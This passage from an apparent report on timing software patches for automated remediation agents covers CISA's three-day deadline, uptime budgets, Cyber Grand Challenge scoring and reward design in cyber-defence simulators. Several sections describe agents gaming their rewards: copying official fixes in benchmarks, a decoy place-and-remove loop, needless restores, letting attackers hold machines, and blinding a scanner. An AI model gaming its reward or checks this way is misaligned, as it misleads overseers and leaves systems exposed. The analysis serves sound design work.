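
With Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the exploit failed the developers' tests. Anthropic has released newer models since, so the failure rate may now be lower. Benchmark scores can also overstate agents' skill. In some trial runs, agents copied the official fix from the web or the project's history.

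One of the bugs shows how such a patch can hurt a service. In PHP, a language that runs many websites, the range() function produces a list of numbers, but it crashed when given certain mixed inputs. A defensive patch that rejects every mixed input stops the crash and passes all the existing tests. But PHP is meant to accept a number together with a number written as text, as in range(9.9, '0'), so a website that relied on this would start showing errors after the update.

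Even the developers' tests check the program in isolation, without a hospital's old laboratory software, a year of accumulated records or a Monday morning's traffic. Load tests also missed the defect behind Microsoft's November outage.

Passing tests should still lower the estimated chance of a fault. If 5% of patches are faulty and the tests catch 80% of those, about 1% of the patches that pass are faulty. The tests couldn't detect those remaining faults, and a first stage run during quiet hours may not either. If the stage's detection rate fell from 90% to 30%, the expected number of outages among the 1,000 machines would be about seven instead of one. The first stage should therefore include some busy hours, such as a Monday morning. Most operators can tolerate that risk because only ten machines are exposed.

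## Patch deadlines, uptime targets and harm to others

An operator cannot always wait for the most convenient day to patch. Outside rules may limit how long it can leave a flaw unpatched or how much downtime it can cause, and most of these rules address only one of the two.

### The three-day deadline for US agencies

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, an order that federal civilian agencies have to follow. It requires them to fix high-risk vulnerabilities fast and lets them defer low-risk ones, as CISA (2026) explained in its announcement. The deadline depends on four yes-or-no criteria:

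- **Exposure:** strangers can reach the machine over a public network such as the internet.
- **Known exploitation:** the flaw is in KEV.
- **Automation:** attackers can reliably automate every step, from finding targets to breaking in.
- **Total control:** a successful attack gives full control of the software or reveals everything on the system.

*How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a deadline for each of the 16 combinations. An asterisk means the agency must also check for signs that an attacker has already got in (forensic triage).

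| Exposed | Automatable | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days* |
| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days* |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days* |

A flaw that meets at least three of the four criteria has a three-day patch deadline. Being listed in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog has the most effect on its own. A flaw that meets only this criterion has a 14-day deadline, while one that only gives an attacker total control can wait until the next major upgrade or rebuild.

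Summaries of the directive can be unreliable. Security vendor Tenable's guide, *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), sets a three-day deadline for every KEV flaw that allows total control, but the directive's table sets 14 days if the machine is unexposed and attackers can't automate the attack. An agent can more safely rely on the machine-readable criteria and deadlines published by CERT/CC than on a summary.

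For each CVE, CISA publishes whether it is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers can automate its exploitation, and how much control it gives them, so an agency has to work out only the exposure of its own machines. The deadline moves when these answers change. Taking a machine off the internet usually lengthens the deadline, but a KEV flaw that can be exploited automatically and gives total control has a three-day deadline whether or not the machine is exposed.

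The directive replaced two older ones. CSO Online's *CISA mulls new three-day remediation deadline for critical flaws* (2026) reports that the first, from 2019, allowed 15 to 30 days to fix serious flaws, depending on their CVSS score. The second, from 2021, gave agencies 14 days for newer flaws in KEV and six months for older ones. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities.

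Agencies had to update their policies immediately and their procedures within 60 days. The deadlines apply in full from 7 December 2026. They run in calendar days and are shorter than those of most mature companies, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026).

Cloud companies that serve the government face similar new vulnerability rules from FedRAMP, the programme that certifies them. The rules take effect on the same day, and a company that still doesn't follow them after 7 March 2027 will lose its certification, according to FedRAMP (2026).

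### The decision tree behind the deadlines

The four criteria draw on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method from Carnegie Mellon that uses a decision tree instead of a score. An analyst answers a few questions from fixed lists of options and follows the matching branches to an action. CISA (2022) published its own guide to the method, which weighs exploitation, effects on safety and how widespread the affected product is.

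SSVC has separate trees for organisations that write patches and for those that install them. The tree for installing a patch has four inputs: whether attacks or exploit code exist, how exposed the system is, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how badly an intrusion would affect people's safety and the organisation's work. It leads to one of four outcomes:

- **Defer:** do nothing for now.
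- **Scheduled:** act in the next regular maintenance period.
- **Out-of-cycle:** act at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary.
- **Immediate:** put every available resource into the fix and pause normal operations if necessary.

The federal directive leaves out the effect on people and the organisation's work. A server that publishes a canteen menu and one that pays out benefits get the same deadline if they match on the factors it does consider. Sunil Gottumukkala, who runs the remediation company Averlon, told Mascellino that knowing a flaw is exploited is half the job, and the other half is knowing "whether it matters in your environment".

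Neither the directive's table nor the SSVC tree has an input for the chance that the patch will break something. An agent can use either one to decide how urgent a flaw is, but it still needs the estimates of patch faults and downtime to choose when and how to patch.

### Uptime targets and error budgets

An uptime target limits downtime but does not limit how long a vulnerability stays exposed. A target of 99.9% allows 0.1% downtime, or 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month. This allowance is called the error budget. Google popularised the idea as a way to settle arguments between engineers who want to release new features and those who keep the service running. Releases continue until the budget is used up.

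For a service on a single machine, a monthly downtime budget of 43.2 minutes would cover eight five-minute restarts. But if each patch has a 2% chance of causing a fault that takes four hours to repair, there is about a 15% chance that eight patches will cause at least one, and each such fault uses more than five months of budget. At 99.99% availability, the monthly budget is only 4.3 minutes, so one five-minute restart would exceed it.

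Mitigations also use the budget. If the operator measures availability by requests, a blocking rule that wrongly drops 0.3% of them uses the whole 43.2 minutes in ten days. If the operator only checks whether the server responds, the same rule uses none of it, so an agent will favour options whose harm the operator doesn't measure.

Some uptime targets are internal and others are promises to customers, often with a refund if the operator misses them. Many contracts exclude maintenance that the operator announces in advance. An agent that follows such a contract literally will not count an announced restart as downtime, even at noon on a Monday.

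### Testing before patching on the power grid

Rules for industrial systems often leave more time because a bad patch can stop physical equipment. CIP-007-6, a mandatory standard for the high-voltage grid from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires operators to assess new security patches at least every 35 days. Within 35 days of each assessment, an operator must install each patch that applies or write a dated plan for mitigating the flaw. An operator with such a plan can hold the patch until a scheduled shutdown.

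A companion standard, CIP-010, requires operators of the most critical control systems to test changes before making them, where that is technically feasible. They can use a test environment, or test on the live system in a way that limits harm. An agent on the grid therefore needs to record what it tested as well as what it installed. A federal power agency such as the Bonneville Power Administration may come under both CISA's rules and NERC's, and could then have three days to test and install a patch.

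### What an agent does with only one rule

*US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that agencies must fix a vulnerable system, disable it or remove it from the internet, so they can meet the three-day deadline without installing anything. An agent whose only goal is to meet deadlines would have a reason to end the service even when a good patch is available, because the patch might fail and cause a missed deadline, while switching off the machine almost never fails.

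Sources disagree on how far the directive allows this. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) counts isolation, mitigation and uninstalling the software as remediation, though Qualys sells a product that does all three. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, interprets CISA's guidance as making the patch the default.

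People also take services offline because of a flaw, sometimes with good reason. In October 2026, two flaws in PHP caused alarm because most websites run on it. CISA advised organisations to patch their PHP systems, or take them offline if they could not patch immediately, and dozens of governments and businesses took their websites down (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*). At that stage, companies had recorded thousands of failed attacks but no confirmed successful one. Taking a ministry's news page offline for a few days was probably a sensible precaution that did little harm, but an agent that considers only patch deadlines would also take an emergency-call system offline.

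An agent scored on how quickly it fixes flaws, rather than on whether it meets deadlines, can improve its average by fixing the easy ones quickly and never touching the hard ones. The usual measure, mean time to remediate, leaves out flaws that are still open, as Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* points out.

An agent scored on uptime has the opposite incentive. Take the hospital records server, with a hazard of 0.00005 a day, and suppose that a successful attack would take it down for three days. Over a month, the chance of a successful attack is about 0.15%, so waiting causes an expected 6.5 minutes of downtime. Patching causes an expected 9.8 minutes, including the restart and the risk of a fault. If the operator scores the agent month by month, it will put off the patch every month, even though patching causes less expected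 downtime over any period longer than about six and a half weeks.

### When both rules apply

Suppose a federal agency takes benefit applications through a website that runs on one server, with no standby. Its uptime target is 99.9%, which allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A fault earlier in the month used 30 of those minutes, leaving 13.2, and the allowance resets in nine days. On Monday, CISA adds a flaw in the server's software to its KEV catalog. The server is exposed, attackers can automate the attack, and a successful attack gives them total control. The patch deadline is Thursday.

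The patch needs 25 minutes of downtime. If the agent patches by Thursday, it exceeds the downtime budget by 11.8 minutes. If it waits until the budget resets, it misses the deadline by six days. A blocking rule would lower the hazard without removing the flaw. Taking the server off the internet would end the service for applicants, and the three-day deadline would still apply.

The agency's agent should patch by Thursday, at the quietest hour, because the directive is a legal order and the uptime target is the agency's own. The example error budget policy in Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) also supports patching, since it exempts security fixes from the freeze on changes. If the patch itself caused a problem, such as breaking the application form, the agency could contact CISA, as CISA's guidance directs agencies to do in special cases.

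The agent shouldn't restart the server immediately, though. Forensic triage is required alongside the patch, and a restart erases any evidence of an intruder in memory. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, summarises CISA's recommended schedule, in which staff collect this evidence before they patch and finish both within 24 hours of the KEV listing.

The answer is less clear for a cloud company that hosts the website. FedRAMP requires it to meet the KEV deadlines "unless there are valid technical reasons not to do so", and a used-up error budget sounds more like a commercial reason than a technical one. But FedRAMP doesn't require the full fix if the provider mitigates the flaw so that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet. A good blocking rule might satisfy both FedRAMP and the uptime promise. If it doesn't, the company should patch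 and pay any refund it owes.

No document establishes whether a private hospital should put patching or uptime first, because the directive doesn't bind it and its uptime target probably doesn't cover security. Someone at the hospital has to decide which takes priority, preferably in writing and before the two first conflict.

An agent should not use the penalties for missing patch deadlines and uptime targets to decide which comes first. The 2021 directive did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, whereas missing an uptime target often costs money. An agent that compared penalties would put avoiding a customer refund ahead of obeying a legal order.

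### Losses that fall on other people

So far, L, D and R in the timing formula have covered only the operator's own losses. An intruder can use a hacked server to attack other organisations, and the server's owner may never notice. A patch fault at a bank can stop its customers from paying rent. An operator that minimises only its own losses will give too little weight to both of these harms to others.

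Adding these losses to the earlier worked example changes the best delay before patching. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders lose three times as much as the operator.

| Losses counted | L | D | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's only | $2 million | $500,000 | 8 days |
| Also outsiders' losses from an intrusion | $8 million | $500,000 | 1 day |
| Also outsiders' losses from a patch fault | $2 million | $2 million | 15 days |
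| All of them | $8 million | $2 million | 8 days |

Counting harm to others favours faster patching only if outsiders lose proportionally more from intrusions than from patch faults. This is likely for an internet-connected camera, because attackers can use it to flood other people's websites with traffic and few people would miss it for ten minutes. A hospital laboratory system that attackers can hardly reach and every ward depends on is closer to the opposite case.

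Economists have mostly studied the people harmed by unpatched machines. In *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, August and Tunca (2006) modelled users who decide whether to buy a program and whether to patch it. Each user who doesn't patch raises the risk for the others who haven't, but has no reason to take that harm into account. August and Tunca compared leaving the decision to users, making patches mandatory, paying users a rebate for patching, and taxing use of the software.

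For commercial software, the rebate was best when both the security risk and the cost of patching were high. When either was low, it was best to leave users alone. For free software, the tax was usually best. Mandatory patching was never the best policy, which makes sense because it also forces patching on users for whom it is expensive and does little good. The model does not include people who depend on a service, such as a bank's customers or a hospital's patients, so it can't show how much patching is too much for them.

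Cavusoglu and colleagues, whose 2008 model favoured matching the operator's update cycle to the vendor's releases, also examined how to get both sides to do this. Having the vendor share the cost of patching can bring the two cycles into line. Making the vendor liable for part of the damage from attacks does not achieve this by itself, unless the cycles already match. This result concerns vendors and their customers, and it doesn't settle whether operators should be liable to third parties.

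If courts made operators pay for all the harm they cause, most of the successful claims would probably be for outages, which would give operators a reason to patch more slowly. A customer who can't pay rent during an outage knows which bank failed, but the victim of an attack that came through thousands of hacked machines can seldom trace it to one owner.

Deadlines don't depend on tracing anybody, but they address only the harm from attacks. A broader loss term in the agent's objective can cover harm from both attacks and downtime, but the operator has to estimate losses it doesn't bear, and it saves money by estimating low. The most sensible combination is to have the agent count outsiders' losses from both, and to keep compulsory deadlines for the flaws most likely to spread harm. The directive's criteria are a reasonable guide to these flaws, since an attack that spreads by itself, as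 WannaCry did, needs machines it can reach and steps it can automate.

### Whether three days is too short

Organisations were patching slowly without such deadlines. They fully fixed only 26% of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a complete fix rose to 43 days, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The strictest deadline will probably apply to few flaws. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, leaving staff more time for the urgent ones.

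The earlier arithmetic supports a short deadline for flaws under active attack. The estimated hazard for a flaw under mass attack was about 0.003 a day, and at that rate the agent in the worked example should patch at once rather than take the full three days. FedRAMP similarly reminds providers that the deadlines are maximums.

For a flaw with the lower hazard of 0.0005 a day, the best delay is eight days, so a three-day deadline would add about $3,700 to the expected cost. The directive can impose this cost because it also sets a three-day deadline for some flaws outside KEV.

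The main objection to a three-day deadline is that it leaves too little time for testing. William Wright of the security company Closed Door Security told CSO Online that the result would be "poorly-tested stopgaps". A staged rollout partly answers this objection, because three days is enough for several six-hour stages, but it doesn't help an agency with a single irreplaceable server. Qualys reports a rollback rate below 0.1% over more than 40 million automatic patch installations, which could still mean nearly 40,000 rollbacks. It recommends this kind of automation mainly for laptops and workstations and advises more care with production servers.

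Some organisations also can't find all the machines they need to patch. Mit Patel of the technology company Assurix told CSO Online that agencies that miss a 14-day deadline will miss a three-day one "by the same margin". According to Tenable, organisations take 36 days to fix half of all flaws in Windows systems and 369 days in network appliances. Many of these appliances face the internet, so they get the shorter deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Chris Butera, the CISA official in charge of the directive, disagrees. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports him as saying that CISA chose three days over 24 hours because agencies could manage three days.

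The November 2026 outages are weak evidence for either side, because the directive doesn't cover the banks or the NSA.

A shared deadline also leaves agencies little time to learn from one another's problems with a patch, so a hidden fault could disrupt many public services at once. Agencies could reduce this risk by agreeing that a few of them will patch their less critical machines within hours and report any problems to the rest, who would still have two days left to patch.

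## Writing the trade-off into a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize a single number, so whoever writes the reward function has to decide how much downtime is worth accepting to prevent an intrusion. DARPA had to make the same decision when it set the scoring for its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which seven systems, without human intervention, each defended a copy of the same running services and attacked their rivals' copies. The final, on 4 August 2016, ran for 96 rounds over about nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The teams programmed their systems by hand rather than training them on the score, but they chose their strategies with the score in mind.

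### How the contest scored a patch

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they helped to design. In each round, each service earned its team

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

- Availability ran from 0 to 1. It fell if the patched program failed functional tests or used over 5% more memory or processing time than the original.
- Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service that round and 1 if any rival did.
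- Evaluation ran from 1 to 2, depending on how many rivals the team's own attacks broke into.

The designers multiplied the availability and security terms partly because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. Multiplying them meant that a service that was down scored zero, however secure it was.

Installing a patch took the service down for one round. This gave rivals time to inspect the patch, and the designers also wanted to imitate real operators, who rarely tolerate downtime. For a team that wasn't attacking, a working service earned 200 points a round, a service that a rival had broken into earned 100, and a service being patched earned nothing. A round of downtime therefore lost as many points as two rounds of intrusion, and patching a service before anyone had attacked it raised the team's score only if it prevented more than two rounds of intrusion. A hospital that weighed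 downtime and intrusion the same way would leave an intruder in its patient database for nearly two hours to avoid a one-hour outage.

### How patching helped and hurt the teams

Shellphish, a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, entered a system called Mechanical Phish. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes how the team chose a patching policy. Patching a service as soon as a rival broke in looked best in theory, but break-ins were too hard to detect. The team also considered never patching, and patching a service only after Mechanical Phish had attacked it, since rivals might copy the attack. It decided to patch everything because it expected attackers to break about 70% of the services, but they broke 20 of the 82 (24%).

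The team also underestimated how often patches would fail. In its own tests, fewer than 2% of patches had broken a program or slowed it too much, so the team stopped testing them. In the final, Mechanical Phish had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches (22%), ten because they had broken the service and seven because they had made it too slow.

Mechanical Phish came third, although rivals broke into fewer of its services than any other team's. It lost about 17,000 points in the rounds when its services were down for patching. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Mechanical Phish* what the system would have scored with other policies.

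| Policy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (what it did) | 254,452 | Third |
| Patch only after attacking the same service | 271,506 | First |
| Never patch | 267,065 | Second |
| Never patch and never attack | 255,678 | Third |

These replays assume that rivals would have behaved the same way whatever Mechanical Phish did. In a separate analysis of DARPA's data, *the only winning move*, fuzzyll (2016) estimated that a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points, also enough for third place and $750,000. That estimate may be slightly too high because it omits any attack that failed against every patched rival but would have worked on an unpatched service. The winner, ForAllSecure's Mayhem, did almost nothing for most of the second half.

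Flawless patches, installed once on each of the 82 services before any attack, would have beaten doing nothing by about 9,500 points. With no intrusions, an idle system would have scored 284,400 points, and by fuzzyll's count intrusions lowered that by 25,900. Downtime from the 82 patches would have lowered it by only about 16,400. But Mechanical Phish's patches were often faulty, and a software bug made it install some services' patches more than once. Patching only the 20 services that attackers went on to break would have lowered the score by about 4,000 points, though no team knew in advance which those were.

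Other teams had trouble reacting to faulty patches. One system usually patched a service only after signs of a break-in, then left the patch in place even if the service had stopped working. At the last minute, its programmers had removed the code for handling poor availability. Another system restored the original program whenever availability dropped, so it sometimes removed good patches when an unrelated service was overloading the same machine.

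In the qualifying round, the organisers had run attacks that they knew would work against every original program, and a team that returned a program unchanged scored zero for it. In the final, only rivals attacked, and a service they broke into still earned half its points. Price and colleagues suggest that keeping the organisers' attacks in the final might have encouraged more defence. Anyone who trains a remediation agent in a simulator faces the same choice, because the simulated attack rate serves as λ in the timing formula. An agent that rarely meets a successful attack in training will learn that patches aren't worth the downtime.

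The availability measure also had loopholes. Each program contained a PDF file that it did not need and code that checked the file for errors. Teams deleted both, then used the memory and time they had saved for generic defences, which the designers had hoped to discourage. DARPA had kept the performance penalty formula secret to prevent gaming, but some teams guessed it wrongly as a result. All but two teams also avoided network filters, the contest's version of a blocking rule, largely because they couldn't predict how many points they would lose by using one.

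### The exchange rates in CAGE 2

Researchers now often train defensive agents in CAGE 2, a simulated company network of 13 machines. The attacker starts on a user's machine and has to pass through the enterprise servers to reach the operational server, which runs the company's operations. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, write the reward for each step of the simulation as

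reward = −0.1 × (h − 1) − s − r − 10 × i

Here h and s are the numbers of user machines and servers that the attacker controls. The variable r is 1 if the agent restores a machine in that step and 0 otherwise. Restoring a machine resets it to a clean state and interrupts its service for one step. The variable i is 1 if the attacker disrupts operations in that step and 0 otherwise. The maximum reward is zero.

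Under this formula, one restore carries the same penalty as leaving an intruder on a user machine for ten steps, or on a server for one. A successful attack on operations carries the same penalty as ten restores. If the intruder could not spread, restoring a user machine would increase the total reward only if the intruder would otherwise stay for more than ten steps, so it would never do so in the last ten steps of an episode.

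Intruders spread, which changes the calculation. Suppose an intruder would stay on a user machine for five more steps, for a total penalty of 0.5. Restoring the machine carries a penalty of 1, and a successful attack on operations carries a penalty of 10. Restoring is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of one such attack by more than five percentage points, because 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 1. The agent has to learn by trial and error how much restoring lowers that chance, from attacks that may come many steps after it skipped a restore.

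The restore penalty is the same for every machine. In a hospital, this would be like giving the same penalty for restarting a receptionist's laptop at night as for restarting the records server at noon. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) points out other doubtful equivalences. An intruder on the operational server brings no larger penalty per step than one on an enterprise server, although the intruder on the operational server is much closer to disrupting operations. The other machines on the operational network count the same as users' machines.

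The rates also depend on how long a step lasts, which the formula doesn't specify. A one-minute restore counts as much as ten minutes of an intruder on a laptop if a step is a minute, but as much as ten hours if a step is an hour. In ten hours, the intruder could copy everything on the disk.

### Simpler rewards

CAGE 2's reward is dense, meaning it scores many conditions and actions, usually at every step. A sparse reward scores only a few situations, such as when the whole network is clean. Dense rewards usually make learning faster, but somebody has to choose how much each added term counts relative to the others.

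Bates and colleagues compared the two approaches in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2, and in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator where an attacker spread along a chain of up to 50 machines. They trained 25 agents for each combination of reward and settings, then tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

The agents could not be compared by reward, because each reward function uses its own scale. Counting compromised machines only at the end of each step would miss cases where an agent let an attacker in and removed it within the same step. The evaluation therefore counted compromised machines twice, once during the step and once at the end, and used the higher number.

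In Yawning Titan, agents did best with a reward of +1 when no machine was compromised and −1 when all were. With this reward, an average of 2.0 machines were compromised, compared with 2.7 with the +1 alone. The two dense rewards, which subtracted a point for each compromised machine, both led to more than six. One of them also penalized the agent's actions. The worst reward, which gave only the −1, led to 10.3. As an agent improves, it loses the whole network less often, so this reward gives it less and less to learn from.

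The results in MiniCAGE were closer. The table gives averages per 100-step episode, except for the two columns on compromised machines, which give the number at a typical step.

| Reward | Machines compromised | In the worst 5% of cases | Attacks on operational server | Restores of operational server | All restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for a clean network | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 66 |
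| −1 for an attack on operations | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 | 17.2 | 29 |
| Both | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 | 7.2 | 75 |
| Standard CAGE 2 reward | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 11.9 | 86 |

Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards for a clean network produce more effective agents with lower-risk policies. But in MiniCAGE, their average advantage was small, and agents trained on the standard reward did better in the worst cases. Those agents allowed about a ninth as many attacks on the operational server as agents trained on the best sparse reward.

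The standard agent caused more downtime in providing that protection. It restored the operational server about 12 times per episode, and each restore interrupts the service for one step. Counting restores and attacks together, the server lost about 12 steps of service with the standard reward and 0.7 with the +1 for a clean network. The standard agent also restored the three enterprise servers a total of 57 times, so each was down about 19% of the time. If all restores count the same, an operator would prefer the standard agent only if one attack on the operational server did at least as much damage as about 80 restores.

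The number of compromised machines cannot settle this choice, because it ignores downtime and gives a laptop the same weight as the operational server. It also favours the clean-network reward, which trains agents on nearly the same measure.

The paper's finding that sparse rewards lead agents to use costly actions sparingly is less well supported. In MiniCAGE, agents with sparse rewards did make fewer restores, 66 against 86, but they still restored a machine in about two of every three steps. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first in each step, agents with either version of the clean-network reward restored a machine in all 100 steps, while agents penalised for each restore did so in 81.

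A sparse reward may be harder for a remediation agent to learn from. Bates and colleagues note that their sparse reward worked partly because each episode began with a clean network, so the agent could earn the reward from the start. A real network always has some unpatched flaws, and an agent that earned a point only when there were none might never earn one. Rewarding each hour in which the service works and no intruder is present would be more practical. But this reward also sets a fixed trade-off between availability and security, since the agent loses exactly as much reward for an hour of downtime as for an hour of intrusion.

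### Charging for risk before an attack

An agent that loses points only when an intrusion happens also has little to learn from, because at a hazard of 0.0005 a day, a simulated machine would be successfully attacked only about once in 2,000 days. The designer could instead charge the expected loss, λ × L, for every day the flaw stays open. With the earlier figure of $2 million for L, this is $1,000 a day. Over a short wait, the total is almost the same on average as charging $2 million for each intrusion, but the agent gets useful feedback every day.

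An agent rewarded for reducing estimated risk learns to lower the estimate, whether or not the estimate is right. If the agent can change the vulnerability scanner's settings, it could also improve its score by making the scanner miss a flaw. The program that calculates the reward should therefore get its data from a source the agent can't alter.

### What practitioners recommend

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports advice from a workshop of 25 specialists. It recommends justifying the reward function by the purpose of the defence, checking it for false equivalences, and preferring sparse rewards where the agent can reach the goal often enough to learn. Two of its authors also wrote the comparison above, so the preference for sparse rewards is not independent support for that comparison's results.

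Their most useful advice for a remediation agent is to simulate ordinary users as well as attackers. An agent trained without simulated users may learn to defend the network in ways that badly disrupt normal work. Simulated users also let the designer replace the fixed restore penalty with one based on the requests that users lose. Restarting an idle laptop would then incur almost no penalty, while restarting the records server at noon would incur a large one.

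Hicks and colleagues also recommend letting actions in the simulator take different lengths of time, since the time needed to scan a machine and the time needed to rebuild it can differ by minutes or hours. They advise judging an agent by what happened on the network, such as which machines attackers reached and where the agent acted most, rather than by its average reward, which measures only how well it has learned the reward formula.

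### Rewards written by a language model

Choosing the numbers takes expert time, so Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to choose them in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*. Their agent defended a simulated network of 15 machines by placing decoys, fake machines that distract an attacker. The original reward, based on expert advice, subtracted 20 points for each decoy and nothing for waiting. When the researchers asked for a more proactive defender, the model produced a reward that added 20 points for each decoy and subtracted 5 for waiting. After a further request, it produced one that subtracted 5 points for either action.

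The table shows how many steps passed before the attacker first did serious damage, leaving out the fastest 5% of attacks.

| Defender's reward | Baseline attacker | "Stealthy" attacker | "Aggressive" attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Paid 20 points per decoy | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Charged 5 points per decoy | 11 | 18 | 15 |

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest using the original defender against the baseline attacker and switching to the one that loses 5 points per decoy against the other two. The evidence for this is weak, because all three attackers followed the same script and differed only in how many points the defender gained or lost for their actions during training. The researchers also ran only 50 test episodes for each combination, so each figure depends on the two or three fastest attacks.

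Rewarding the agent for placing decoys never slowed the attacker more than penalizing it 5 points for placing them did. The reward also let an agent raise its score without protecting anything, by repeatedly placing a decoy and removing it. Each round gained 10 points, even after the 10-point penalty for removal. The smaller recurring rewards and penalties for the two actions cancelled out.

A designer can offer extra points for progress without creating such a loop. Bates and colleagues cite a 1999 result that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if it takes the form

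bonus = γ × V(new state) − V(old state)

V is the value the designer assigns to each state of the network, and γ, slightly below 1, is the factor by which training discounts each later step. If a network with a decoy has a value of 20 and one without has a value of zero, placing the decoy adds about 20 points to the reward and removing it subtracts 20. After discounting, the two cancel exactly. It is still unclear whether this method works for an agent that sees only part of the network and so can't be sure which state the network is in.

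### How an agent games its reward

An agent games its reward when it scores well without doing what the designer wanted. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score.

The Yawning Titan agents that restored a machine at every step made some of those restores needlessly. The attacker did nothing in 10% of steps, so about ten of an agent's 100 restores followed no attack. The agent could not detect whether an attack had just happened, and its reward function did not penalize restores. On a real network, each of those ten restores would have caused an outage with no benefit. Agents that lost half a point per restore restored machines less often, but attackers held an average of 5.7 machines instead of 0.9.

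A reward can also pay an agent to ignore an attack. One of Yawning Titan's published reward functions gives half a point for doing nothing and charges one point for restoring a machine. It charges for compromised machines only when more than 30% of the network is compromised. On a network of 50 machines, an attacker can therefore hold 15 before the agent loses any points. If the attacker takes a machine in nine steps out of ten, this lasts about 17 steps, in which an idle agent earns about 8 points. An agent that restored a machine at every step would lose 17. The higher-scoring policy is to let the attacker take 15 machines and begin defending when it takes another. (Bates and colleagues simplified this reward before using it, so none of their agents trained on it.)

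The same incentive appears whenever a reward counts downtime more fully than stolen data. Mujtaba and colleagues study how to adjust a trained agent's priorities without retraining it. They give the example of an agent that leaves a compromised machine running to avoid interrupting its users, while the intruder copies their files without their noticing.

Designers can find some of these faults before they train anything. Price and colleagues recommend working out how a few simple strategies would score, including doing nothing and only defending. For a remediation agent, the list should also include restarting everything every night and waiting to act until just before a penalty begins. If any of these scores better than a policy a competent administrator would choose, the reward function needs changing.

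## Limits and adjustable priorities in place of one fixed weight

If a reward formula uses a fixed exchange rate between downtime and intrusions, that rate has to be correct before training starts. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024) points out that such a weighted sum sets the trade-off in advance and users can't change it. Many operators also don't think in exchange rates. A hospital manager may not know how many minutes of downtime are as bad as one intrusion, but still be sure that the records system must not be down for more than 40 minutes a month.

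### A budget for downtime

A constrained decision process looks for the policy with the lowest expected intrusion loss among those that keep expected downtime within a budget. If I is the expected intrusion loss in dollars, M the expected downtime in minutes and B the budget, the problem is to

minimise I, subject to M ≤ B

The usual method converts the limit into a price by minimising a formula called the Lagrangian:

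I + μ × (M − B)

The multiplier μ is a charge in dollars per minute and starts at zero in training. After each batch of simulated months, the training program raises μ if average downtime was over budget and lowers it if downtime was under budget, but never below zero.

Suppose that the same four patches are waiting every month and the budget is 30 minutes.

| Machine to patch | Downtime | Intrusion loss avoided | Loss avoided per minute |
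|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 5 minutes | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Mail server | 10 minutes | $8,000 | $800 |
| Records server | 20 minutes | $6,000 | $300 |
| Print server | 25 minutes | $2,500 | $100 |

The agent patches the web and mail servers and has 15 minutes left, too few to patch the records server. But since the limit applies to average downtime, it can patch the records server in three months out of four. One more minute of budget would then lower the expected intrusion loss by $300, so μ settles at $300, the implied price of a minute of downtime. The operator can use this price to check the budget. If the operator thinks a minute of service is worth about $50, the budget is too tight.

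No fixed price reliably produces this policy. Above $300 a minute the agent never patches the records server, below $300 it always does, and at exactly $300 it has no reason to prefer either. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of rewards leads to the best policy. The paper's solution is to let the multipliers keep changing while the agent runs and to include them in what it observes. For the records server, μ would move above and below $300, and the agent would patch in about three months out of four.

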